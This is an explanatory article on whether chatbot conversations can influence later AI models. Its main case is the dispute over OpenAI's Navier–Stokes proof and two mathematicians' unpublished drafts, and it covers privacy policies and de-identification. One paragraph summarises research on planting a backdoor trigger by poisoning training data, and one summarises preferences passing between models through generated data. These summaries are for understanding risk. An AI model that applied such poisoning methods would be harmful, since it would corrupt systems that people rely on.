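Lawsuits have brought outsiders closer to the data. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over its use of the newspaper's articles, and during the case it demanded a sample of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI says the newspaper first asked for 1.4 billion and later for 20 million, hoping to find people using ChatGPT to get around its paywall. OpenAI objected that nearly all the users whose conversations were requested had nothing to do with the case. The court ordered the company to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order in January 2026.

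OpenAI drew the sample at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, excluding business, education and API customers. Only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would see the conversations, and they could not publish them outside the court process. OpenAI also wanted them to view the conversations only in a secure environment, under strict legal rules.

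This lets the newspaper's lawyers see what people typed and what ChatGPT replied, including any passages it reproduced from articles. But a record of a conversation doesn't show whether the company later trained on it. The sample also ends long before the disputes of 2026. De-identification would make a particular mathematician's work harder to find, even though the mathematics would remain.

The newspaper's lawyers had also searched some of OpenAI's training data directly. In a November 2024 letter to the court, they said they had looked for their clients' articles on two virtual machines that OpenAI had provided. They also complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their search results, though they did not think this was deliberate. The search shows that outsiders can examine a frontier company's training data under confidentiality rules, but it took a lawsuit by a large newspaper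 with the lawyers and experts to pursue it. A mathematician who had suspicions about a model's training data but no copyright claim would find it hard to get the same access.

### What the Canadian commissioners could see

Four Canadian privacy regulators, one federal and three provincial, spent three years investigating ChatGPT. They published their findings in May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The report covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT when the investigation began.

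The regulators asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational considerations. They relied instead on written statements that OpenAI sent through its lawyers, interviews with several employees, and their own tests of ChatGPT as ordinary users. They also read public sources for context, but did not use them as evidence for their findings.

They still obtained details that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give. More than 99% of the two models' pretraining data was publicly accessible, and the rest was licensed. OpenAI also used conversations with ChatGPT in fine-tuning, a part of post-training. It first separated them from users' accounts, removed personal identifiers, and excluded the conversations of people who had opted out. Even a small amount of data can matter at that stage, so the 99% figure is a poor guide to how much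 users' conversations influenced the models.

The regulators rejected OpenAI's description of its collection of personal information as incidental, and found that it had collected too much from the internet and from third parties. They could reach these conclusions largely from what OpenAI admitted. But to check whether the company's filters had actually removed every conversation that a user had opted out of, they would have needed access to the data or to the records of how OpenAI processed it.

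The regulators were in much the same position as Buckmaster on that kind of question, though a company takes a greater legal risk by misleading a regulator. They did establish that OpenAI had kept the datasets containing Canadians' personal information and was still using them to train models. So at least some of the old training data still exists, and OpenAI could let someone search it.

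## How could a private conversation with a chatbot influence a later model?

A conversation can influence a model even when none of its sentences are in the training data. If OpenAI let an auditor search that data for a mathematician's draft and the auditor didn't find it, the draft could still have influenced the model. The company may train on the conversation itself or on something derived from it. A model may read the conversation while working on a problem, or someone at the company may read it or hear about it. Each of these leaves different records, and a company can truthfully deny one without denying the others.

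### The company trains on the text

In the simplest case, someone talks to a chatbot through an account whose settings allow training. The company copies the conversation, detaches it from the account, masks personal details, and may then select it for a training dataset. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms that the company may train ChatGPT further on users' conversations unless they opt out. It doesn't explain how OpenAI chooses among those conversations. The company might want a long exchange that ends in a correct proof, or a filter might discard it as too unusual.

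The main record of whether a conversation was used in training is the training dataset, if the company has kept it. To use it, an investigator would also need a list of the datasets used for each checkpoint and the history of the user's privacy settings. A denial would have to be something like "we trained none of the models involved, at any stage, on conversations from this account". "Nobody looked at your data" is not enough, because a training program can process a conversation that no person ever opens. A company can make the full denial most confidently if the account had opted out from the start, since it then only has to show that its filter for opted-out accounts worked.

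### The company trains on something derived from the text

Ratings are the most familiar example. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company can train a model to write more answers like the ones people preferred. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the questions and answers published with it, human reviewers also assess whether responses were inaccurate or low-quality and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses.

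A company could also turn users' questions into practice problems. OpenAI writes that it may use "information and our models" to generate synthetic prompts and other training materials, but doesn't specify whether the information includes chats. It is more explicit about data that business customers choose to share from its programming interface (the API), which it uses to identify usage patterns, measure quality and "inform future evaluation and training". Suppose a mathematician asks ChatGPT whether an inequality in his argument holds, and a program later turns the question into a practice problem. The next model might then learn to prove that step without being trained on anything he wrote.

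If an older model trained on the draft, synthetic data from that model can have the same effect on a newer one, even when the company leaves the draft itself out of the newer model's training data.

A search for a conversation's original sentences would probably miss any ratings, practice problems or synthetic text derived from it. An investigator would need records linking each of these to the conversation, and a company that separates conversations from accounts has a reason not to keep such records. A company's denial that the conversation influenced a new model would have to cover all the derived material, as well as the training of any older model that wrote data for the new one, and few companies could honestly make that denial. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models.

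### A model reads the text while it works

Chatbots can look up stored material without being trained on it. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* says that when the memory feature is on, ChatGPT may remember details from one conversation and use them in the same person's later ones. These details normally pose little risk of helping a rival because they belong to one account.

A conversation usually has to leave the user's account before someone else's model can read it. Users sometimes release the text themselves by sharing a link. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI once made shared chats available to search engines, then removed the feature after a public backlash. Deleting a chat may not undo the sharing, since Google notes that the public link to a shared Gemini chat stays up after the user deletes the chat. ChatGPT can also use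 its memories when it writes queries for outside search providers, so part of an unpublished idea could in principle leave the account that way.

A company could also give its own agents access to stored conversations. This would take a deliberate decision, and any use of that access should appear in the agents' logs. The statement "The model did not look up user data" is an adequate denial of such use if it covers every agent on the project and the company has checked the logs. It does not deny that the model was trained on the conversations.

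### Someone at the company reads the text or hears about it

OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, to give support, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve models. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, citing leaked internal documents and real prompts, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Google tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

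A reviewer who recognised a good idea could mention it to a colleague or put it in a prompt. But most reviewers would have no reason to look for an unpublished proof and would struggle to judge one. More often, people at a company probably hear that somebody has solved a problem, but not how. That is still useful, because it suggests the problem is worth a large amount of computing power. OpenAI says it began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour.

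OpenAI says it monitors and logs all access to user content, so it should be able to find out who opened a particular chat, at least while the chat is attached to an account. A rumour leaves much less evidence, perhaps a few messages and people's memories. To rule out this kind of influence, the company would have to ask everyone who chose the problem, wrote the prompts or guided the agents what they had seen and heard, and when. People who knew that the work existed could still truthfully say, "We did not see their work."

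### What do the companies' policies allow?

King and colleagues read 28 documents from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The companies often write only that they "may" use chats, and the researchers assume that a company does unless it says otherwise. This assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it doesn't show that a company used any particular conversation. Apart from a late change at Anthropic, the study describes policies as of May 2025.

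The table sets out more recent rules from the three companies whose models matter most here.

| | OpenAI: ChatGPT and Codex | Anthropic: Claude and Claude Code | Google: Gemini app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal accounts | May train unless the user opts out | May train if the user's setting allows it | May train while the "Keep Activity" setting is on, as it is by default for adults |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default | An administrator controls the settings, and separate terms may apply |
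| Earlier chats after an opt-out | No promise; the opt-out covers new conversations | Anthropic leaves them out of future training runs | No promise; the opt-out covers future chats, and users can delete earlier ones |
| Main exceptions to the opt-out | Feedback | Feedback; chats flagged for safety review | Feedback; the making of "anonymized data" |
| How long chats are kept | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to five years for training, otherwise normally 30 days | 18 months by default; up to three years if a person has reviewed them |

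Paying for an account doesn't necessarily keep its chats out of training. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists data sharing as on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, though Pro costs $200 a month. But OpenAI has promised not to train on data from the free accounts it offers to 100,000 academics, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Two co-authors who use the same model on the same draft may therefore have different protection, and the draft could still be used for training through the less protected account.

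Users can accidentally make a private conversation available for training by giving feedback. If a user who has opted out of training rates a single ChatGPT answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company also stores the whole conversation after a rating and may train on it. The same applies to Anthropic's business customers who send feedback. When a user gives Google feedback, it collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and any data from connected apps that appears in them. A mathematician who gives a thumbs up to a helpful lemma could therefore make the surrounding draft available for training.

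Codex has its own setting for training on "full environments", which presumably means the files and code around a task as well as the conversation. Opting out in ChatGPT or through OpenAI's privacy portal doesn't change this setting. OpenAI's page now names Codex among the services whose content it may use. The version of 13 March 2026 gave ChatGPT, Sora and Operator as examples, but not Codex. It introduced them with "such as", so the page may have covered Codex all along, but a mathematician who read it that spring could easily have missed this.

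In 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose, after which they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. Anthropic presents this as a choice for users, while King and colleagues classify it as a switch to training by default. The change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code used through those accounts, but not Claude for Work, Claude for Education or the API.

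Anthropic's opt-out is the only one of the three that clearly covers earlier chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, once a user turns the setting off, the company won't use previous or new conversations in future training. But it won't remove earlier conversations from training runs already in progress or from finished models. If a mathematician opts out a week before finishing a proof, the company may already have trained on the early drafts.

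Google users can opt out by turning off Keep Activity, but this also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Google Docs, Google Drive and several other services. Google keeps later chats for 72 hours and doesn't train its AI models on them unless the user sends feedback. However, according to its privacy notice, the user's settings don't control whether Google processes chats to create anonymised data "to improve Google services". It is hard to tell whether those improvements could include a model learning something indirectly.

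All three companies also offer temporary or incognito chats that they don't use to improve their models, although here too Google can use the text if the user gives feedback. Because these chats don't stay in the user's history, they suit quick questions better than long projects, such as a year of work on one theorem. If a user saves a temporary ChatGPT conversation, it becomes an ordinary one and follows the account's training settings.

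### What does de-identification remove?

Before training on conversations, companies try to remove information that identifies the users. OpenAI (2025) detaches conversations from accounts and uses a tool called Privacy Filter to mask details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses in training data. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes detaching chats from the user's ID and filtering or obscuring sensitive data.

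In an invented example, a user writes, "Maria Ortiz here, from Leeds. The error terms cancel in pairs if we reverse the order of summation." A good filter would remove the name and perhaps the city, but it would leave the second sentence because it identifies nobody. OpenAI wants its filter to preserve "valuable context", which here is the mathematics, so a filter that worked perfectly could still pass Ortiz's whole idea to the next model.

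De-identification also makes it harder to find out whether Ortiz's conversations were used in training. In an ordinary database, an employee can look up her account and list her conversations. The de-identified copy may have no account number to look up, and OpenAI says it doesn't index training data by individual identity. The company may be able to say that it trained on a certain type of chat during a certain month, but not whether hers were included.

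If Ortiz supplied her drafts, OpenAI could still use a program to search for their unusual phrases and formulas. But a match would reconnect the text to her, and OpenAI promises in its *US privacy policy* not to try to re-identify de-identified information unless the law requires it. OpenAI could reasonably read this promise as preventing a search, even though its purpose is to protect people like Ortiz. The policy states no exception for authors who ask for one, so she might need a court order, or at least a rule change that lets users consent to re-identification.

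Deleting the original doesn't solve the problem either, because OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and detached them from the account. Ortiz could lose the copy in her account while OpenAI keeps one without her name. Exporting the conversation first would at least preserve her evidence.

Anthropic's rules suggest that a company can keep more control than this. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years, but it promises that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training. It doesn't explain how it matches a deleted chat to the copy in its training system, but it presumably needs some way to do so, perhaps a code that doesn't contain the user's name. Such a code could also help an author find out whether the company had used her work.

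### How much can one conversation matter?

One draft is a tiny part of the pretraining data, but it could be a larger share of the post-training data, which is a smaller set. For example, if a company used one billion tokens for post-training, a 20,000-token draft would make up 20 parts in a million, ten thousand times its share of a 10-trillion-token pretraining set. But experiments on memorisation and planted text show that a draft's share of the data is a poor measure of its influence.

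Models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, even though, as OpenAI and Anthropic both stress, they don't store it the way a database does. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether the models continued them exactly. One model with six billion parameters had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models memorised more, and models were more likely to reproduce passages that occurred more often in the data.

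*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Companies remove duplicates partly for this reason. A long mathematical project produces many near-duplicates, because the author keeps pasting the latest draft into the chatbot with a few lines changed. A program that removes only identical documents may keep many of these versions.

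A model can memorise a passage without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained models on biographies of invented people. When each person had only one biography, the models could memorise the text but mostly failed to answer simple questions about it. They did much better when the training data contained several rewordings of each biography. If the same holds for mathematics, a single draft may teach a later model little, while a dozen chats that approach the same idea in different ways could teach it more. Synthetic rewordings might also help a later model learn an idea that it would not have learned from the original text.

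The best evidence that a small number of documents can influence a model comes from research on sabotage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in the pretraining data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model of any tested size produce gibberish in response to the trigger, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted text made up about 0.00016% of the training data.

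So a tiny share of the data can change a model's behaviour. But the researchers designed all 250 documents to teach one simple association, and they tested it with the exact trigger phrase. A mathematician's chats contain false starts, corrections and many topics, and the later model gets no trigger. It has to pick out an idea from one argument that would help with another problem, and then complete the rest of the proof.

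A model trained on text written by another model can also pick up that model's preferences. In Cloud, Le and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a model instructed to love owls generated lists of numbers. The researchers filtered the lists and trained another copy of the same underlying model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting parameters.

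The owl experiment shows that checking synthetic data for suspicious words can't rule out every influence from the model that wrote it. It is much weaker evidence that a proof could pass between models in this way. The experiment tested a fondness for owls, a general tendency that can slightly affect each of thousands of number lists. It did not test whether number lists can carry a specific piece of information, such as a proof idea. An older model could more easily pass on such an idea by writing it into a worked example.

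None of these studies measures how much a model learns from a research idea in a few private chats. They test whether models repeat a text, answer questions about it, respond to a trigger or acquire a preference. To measure the effect on discovery, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the chats and compare how often they solve the problem. The models would also have to be strong enough to solve it at all, so most outsiders could not run the experiment.

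Even an effect too small to notice in a single conversation could matter when a company makes many attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the key idea on each attempt. In 10,000 independent attempts, it has about a 10% chance of finding the idea at least once. If training on someone's drafts raised the chance per attempt to 1 in 10,000, the overall chance would be about 63%.

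## Did OpenAI's Navier-Stokes model learn from two mathematicians' unpublished drafts?

OpenAI's search for a Navier–Stokes proof used about 10,000 agents at once, so even a faint hint in the training data might have determined whether it succeeded. Tristan Buckmaster and his collaborator Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on closely related problems and had put their drafts into Codex throughout. Nobody has produced direct evidence that OpenAI's model learned from those drafts. In the statement that made the dispute public, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything."

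### Fluids with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. In symbols:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and p is its pressure. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The terms on the right are the push from pressure, the friction between neighbouring parcels (ν is the viscosity), and f, an outside force such as gravity or a propeller. The second equation means the fluid keeps its volume. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Setting f to zero gives the unforced version of either problem.

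The famous question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time. Friction evens out differences in speed, so specialists expected blow-up to be harder to produce in Navier–Stokes than in Euler, and they saw a solution for Euler as a major step. The official prize problem has four versions. Versions A and B state that an unforced fluid always stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats in every direction. OpenAI proved versions C and D, which allow a smooth outside force and state that a fluid can break down in those two settings.

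A mathematician can pick any flow, put it into the Navier–Stokes equation and define the force as whatever is left over. The force must stay smooth, but in a blow-up the speeds become infinite, and the leftover usually does too. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains that the difficulty is to find a flow in which the terms that become infinite cancel. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) shows that the force can be kept below any chosen limit if the fluid is already moving at the start.

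Many specialists still regard the unforced problem as the real one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that ten days after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the company's method can never work without a specially designed force. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper in which they argue that unforced fluids can blow up too. The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the paper depends on a numerical calculation the two mathematicians had not yet released.

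Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, developed the forced route. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how they construct an infinite sequence of "layers", each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a new solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, and the prize rules require a smooth one. Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to make the combined force smooth.

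### From breakthrough to announcement

Alpöge works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, though Buckmaster describes their project as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. The two used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, running Codex mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. They made slow progress for most of the year.

- 15 August: Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They verify it in Lean on 22 August and start turning it into something people can read.
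- 28 August: OpenAI begins training a new internal model.
- 1 September: OpenAI's researchers hear a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems. They set agents to work on all the open ones, along with some other problems.
- 2 September: Alpöge contacts an OpenAI employee, according to Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics team. The next day, Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour, without naming the problem.
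- 5 September: the agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them.
- 6 September: Buckmaster has two calls with Bubeck and another OpenAI mathematician.
- 7 September: at 11:58 pm in New York, Buckmaster posts the pair's results and his statement.
- 8 September: OpenAI announces its proof about 12 hours later. It recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem.

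Buckmaster says that on the calls Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship and that, when Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says they were discussing who might write up OpenAI's own Navier–Stokes proof, and that he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the team had acted with integrity. TNW had not verified either account, and the dispute provides little evidence about what the model learned from.

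The date on which OpenAI first gave its agents the forced versions would be more useful for answering that question. The company says it suggested versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others, but not when each group started. After the calls, Buckmaster believed that the work had begun on the unforced problem. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, he alleged that OpenAI turned to forcing after learning of the pair's work. If the first prompts for C and D date from 1 September, OpenAI was trying the forced problem before either mathematician had been in touch. If they date from two or three days later, somebody had time to pass on the word "forced". OpenAI says it offered the pair "visibility into all of the prompts", so it should be able to establish the date.

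OpenAI's decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes also came partway through. Its agents solved an Euler problem after about 50 hours, and the company says this persuaded it to move agents over from the other Millennium problems. The move therefore happened around Thursday 3 September at the earliest. By then Alpöge had been in touch, and Buckmaster wrote that day. Buckmaster is known for research on these equations, and OpenAI's paper cites some of it, so his name alone could have suggested which problem the rumour was about. No one could have learned from his name how to solve the problem, and the Euler result was reason enough to move the agents.

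### What OpenAI has denied

OpenAI and its staff have given several differently worded answers to the question about the drafts. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes Bubeck's answer at a press briefing, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes the statement OpenAI gave The New York Times the following evening.

| Date | What OpenAI said | What this covers | What it leaves open |
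| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 September, on the calls (Buckmaster's account) | The model "did not look up user data" | What the agents read while they worked | Training; Buckmaster says he asked again about it and got no answer |
| 8 September, Bubeck to reporters | "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models" | What staff gave the agents | Training |
| 8 September, announcement | Neither researchers nor agents saw the work before its release; de-identified data from the pair's usage may have helped improve the models, though this is "unlikely" | Staff, agents and training | Whether such data did help, and how |
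| 9 September, to The New York Times | It is "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months influenced the system, "including training" | Every kind of influence from those prompts | Earlier prompts, Alpöge's own use of OpenAI's products, and how OpenAI knows |

The denials about the agents and the staff are consistent with each other. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, also said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live access to the web. (The agents did have a stored copy of the internet, but unpublished drafts wouldn't be in it.) There is still some reason to want the logs, because none of OpenAI's monitoring systems detected an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki, according to TNW. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout the Navier–Stokes effort, and nothing public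 suggests that they reached anyone's account.

An influence through training is harder to rule out. Of these statements, only the 8 September announcement covers everything the pair ever did in OpenAI's products, and in it the company concedes that it can't exclude an influence. The programmer Simon Willison asked what it means for a company to use someone's data to "improve" its models. It could mean that the model picked up a mathematical idea, or that it got slightly better at editing formulas because thousands of users, including Buckmaster, had complained about its formatting. OpenAI's wording covers both cases, and the company gave no reason for calling an influence unlikely.

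A day later, OpenAI's wording changed from "cannot rule out" to "impossible". Both statements can be true because the second covers much less material. It concerns only one person, one product and the period since about 9 July. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August and the Lean proof a week later, but not roughly the first ten months of the project. The second statement also mentions only "prompts". Most readers would take this to include the files that Codex worked on, but OpenAI didn't say so.

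OpenAI did not explain why it specified two months, and no public explanation seems to have followed. The company might have known that no user conversations after early July had entered the training data of any model involved. It could then be certain about Buckmaster's recent prompts without finding them, but not as certain about older ones. This would fit OpenAI's wording well. Another possibility is that Buckmaster's settings had excluded his data since the summer. GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff of 6 August doesn't help much, since the proof came from a different model whose cutoff OpenAI hasn't given.

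The categorical statement is still some evidence, because employees who knew it was false could expose it and OpenAI had no need to go further than it had the day before. It also covers the drafts that would have been most useful to a competitor. Those drafts would also have had to pass through OpenAI's collection, de-identification and selection within about two weeks of the breakthrough to reach the new model, or perhaps three if they arrived in time for the version with further training.

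By Buckmaster's account, the older drafts came from earlier months, when the pair worked through the literature and improved preliminary results, up to a proof of blow-up under a smooth force for fluid in a porous material, which is a simpler problem. A model trained on those drafts could have learned which route the two had chosen and some techniques for smoothing a force, but not the Euler proof, which didn't exist yet.

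It is also not publicly known whether OpenAI was entitled to train on any of this. According to TNW, the facts that could settle the matter include which products and plans the pair used. If they used a business account or the API, OpenAI would not have trained on their data by default. Buckmaster has said that he pays OpenAI a large bill from his research funds, but several kinds of account would fit that description.

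### Was the force a giveaway?

Buckmaster became suspicious when OpenAI's staff told him that their proof used a force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* quotes him as writing that this was "a bright red flag" because almost nobody else he knew of was working on that approach. Scientific American reports that most experts leave the force out when they write down the problem because they assume it doesn't affect whether a fluid blows up. Martínez-Zoroa told Howlett that most other groups were studying fluids without a force.

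But agents may not share the specialists' habits. Fluid dynamicists avoided the forced problem largely because it seemed artificial. A group of agents given version C sees the force in the problem statement and has every reason to use it. The groups given A and B had to prove that fluids never break down, which may be false. If OpenAI really did try all four versions from the start, a forced proof is the kind of success one would expect, because the force makes the problem easier.

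Much of the route was also public. Agents could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers in their stored copy of the internet, and the model had probably seen some of them in pretraining. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), a later reworking of the forced blow-up, cites a 2024 paper on blow-up in porous media "with a smooth source". So the step from rough forces to smooth ones had also begun in public, in the same simple setting where Buckmaster and Alpöge started. The step wasn't complete, since a 2026 paper that *Part II* also cites extends the result to forces that are uniformly smooth in space and time. Still, a model did not need private drafts to learn that smooth forcing was worth trying.

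OpenAI's Euler result is the best mathematical evidence against the suspicion. Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved that a frictionless fluid can blow up with a smooth force. OpenAI says that nearly 100 of its agents found a blow-up with no force, and Bubeck told reporters that they used totally different methods. This theorem is stronger in one respect, because zero is a smooth force. A model that relied on the drafts would more likely have produced the result they contained, a blow-up with a smooth force.

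This doesn't exclude an influence on the Navier–Stokes proof. A model may use an idea in one problem and not in another, and the disputed proof is the forced one. But if OpenAI's description is right, the Euler result shows that the model could solve a problem of this difficulty for which the drafts had no ready answer. That makes it more believable that it could do so again two days later, especially since OpenAI gave the Euler solution to the agents that then worked on Navier–Stokes.

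### How alike are the proofs?

OpenAI says the proofs "differ significantly", and Altman wrote that "the approaches appear to be different." Scientific American reported the same day that the Navier–Stokes proof "did follow a similar method" to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach behind it. Quanta Magazine also wrote that both teams "relied heavily" on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two the heroes of the story.

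These judgements all date from the first day, when hardly anyone could have worked through OpenAI's 166 pages, and none includes a step-by-step comparison of the arguments. The judgements may also be compatible. Both teams approached the problem by designing a smooth force, so their methods are broadly similar, but they could still have built quite different flows.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into an ever thinner column. If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the column's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The speeds inside grow like τ^(−1/2−h), so they become infinite as τ reaches zero. The energy inside still shrinks to zero, because it is proportional to the speed squared times the volume, which scales like τ^(−1−2h) × τ^(3/2−h) = τ^(1/2−3h).

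The main terms of the equation balance inside the column but not around its edge, where the vortex joins calmer fluid. The force needed to make up the difference there would become infinite. The proof fixes this by adding rings of small, rapidly oscillating pulses. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, which then grows by drawing energy from the vortex until friction damps it. On average, the pulses carry just enough momentum across the ring to cancel the infinite part of the mismatch. The pulses become finer as the blow-up approaches, and after further corrections the remaining force is smooth.

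Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, as Quanta Magazine describes it, produces the singularity by combining infinitely many layers, whereas in OpenAI's proof the vortex produces the singularity and an infinite supply of pulses keeps the force smooth. Both use structures at ever smaller scales, but the difference in how they use them supports OpenAI's claim that its proof is more than a small extension of the existing programme. The comparison covers only outlines, though, and a specialist might find a shared trick in the estimates.

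If part of the proof did resemble Buckmaster's way of thinking, the model could have learned it from work he published years before. OpenAI's paper credits earlier work on the Euler equations for the use of oscillations to supply a missing stress. It also cites a well-known paper by Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol that applies a related technique, convex integration, to Navier–Stokes.

The first version of OpenAI's paper did not cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Emily Riehl (2026) noticed this, and also that OpenAI had replaced the file on the evening of 8 September with one that was a page longer. She pointed readers to the copies in the Internet Archive. The omission was a serious failure to give credit, but it does not settle whether the agents used the two mathematicians' papers. The agents may have worked without them, or they may have used them and lost track of the source.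 OpenAI could find out at least whether the agents opened the papers, if it kept a record of what they read.

The paper's author line doesn't help people trace the strategy either, since it names only "OpenAI", as the unit-distance paper's did. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay that an anonymous researcher published through the Belgian Mathematical Society, objects that this hides where the strategy came from.

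### What the rumour gave away

In a post that TNW quotes, Altman confirmed that OpenAI had heard talk of a success by Anthropic's models and wanted to see whether its own could match it. This explains the suspicious timing of OpenAI's work, which started within weeks of the pair's breakthrough. OpenAI could have heard about the breakthrough without training on the drafts.

The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved two Millennium problems was wrong, as they had solved neither. But it suggested that AI models of roughly current strength could solve a famous problem, which is valuable for a company to know when deciding how to use its computing power. If a search costs $5 million and the company thinks it has a 1% chance of success, it has to expect to spend $500 million per solution. If a rumour raises its estimate to 25%, the figure falls to $20 million.

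The actual cost was of a similar order of magnitude. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, and Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison compared the situation to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw in a program can now be enough for someone to find it, because they can have agents search until they do. Mathematicians have always benefited from hearing that a rival has succeeded, but until recently they needed months or years to catch up.

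It is unclear whether OpenAI also heard which method the pair had used. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to the company. OpenAI's statement that nobody there "saw" the work before its release doesn't quite rule out that somebody mentioned forcing in conversation. Bubeck argues that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and so couldn't contribute meaningfully to the mathematics, but telling some agents to concentrate on version C takes no expertise. However, he also says he was surprised to learn on the call that the pair had solved Euler and not Navier–Stokes. If that is true, the information that reached him was poor and probably didn't include the method.

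Publishing sooner would have helped Buckmaster and Alpöge against this kind of leak. Privacy settings and promises not to train on drafts don't protect mathematicians from it. The two had a verified proof for Euler on 22 August but held it back because they wanted people to be able to read the argument. They then hurried because of the rumour and released a paper that Buckmaster called "AI slop".

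## Did a mathematician's ChatGPT conversations feed the non-sofic group proof?

About a month before Buckmaster questioned OpenAI about his drafts, Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology had asked the company a similar question. OpenAI's model Astra had just proved that non-sofic groups exist, using a theorem from a 2019 paper by Thom and Gábor Kun. Thom had spent months discussing extensions of that theorem with ChatGPT. An OpenAI researcher answered him in one sentence, which Thom later called misleading. Nobody has shown that the chats influenced the model, and Thom doesn't claim to have done so.

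### What the model proved

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube or the shuffles of a deck of cards, which mathematicians call permutations. Hungary's Rényi Institute (2026), where Kun works, explains that a group is sofic if shuffles of large enough decks can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy.

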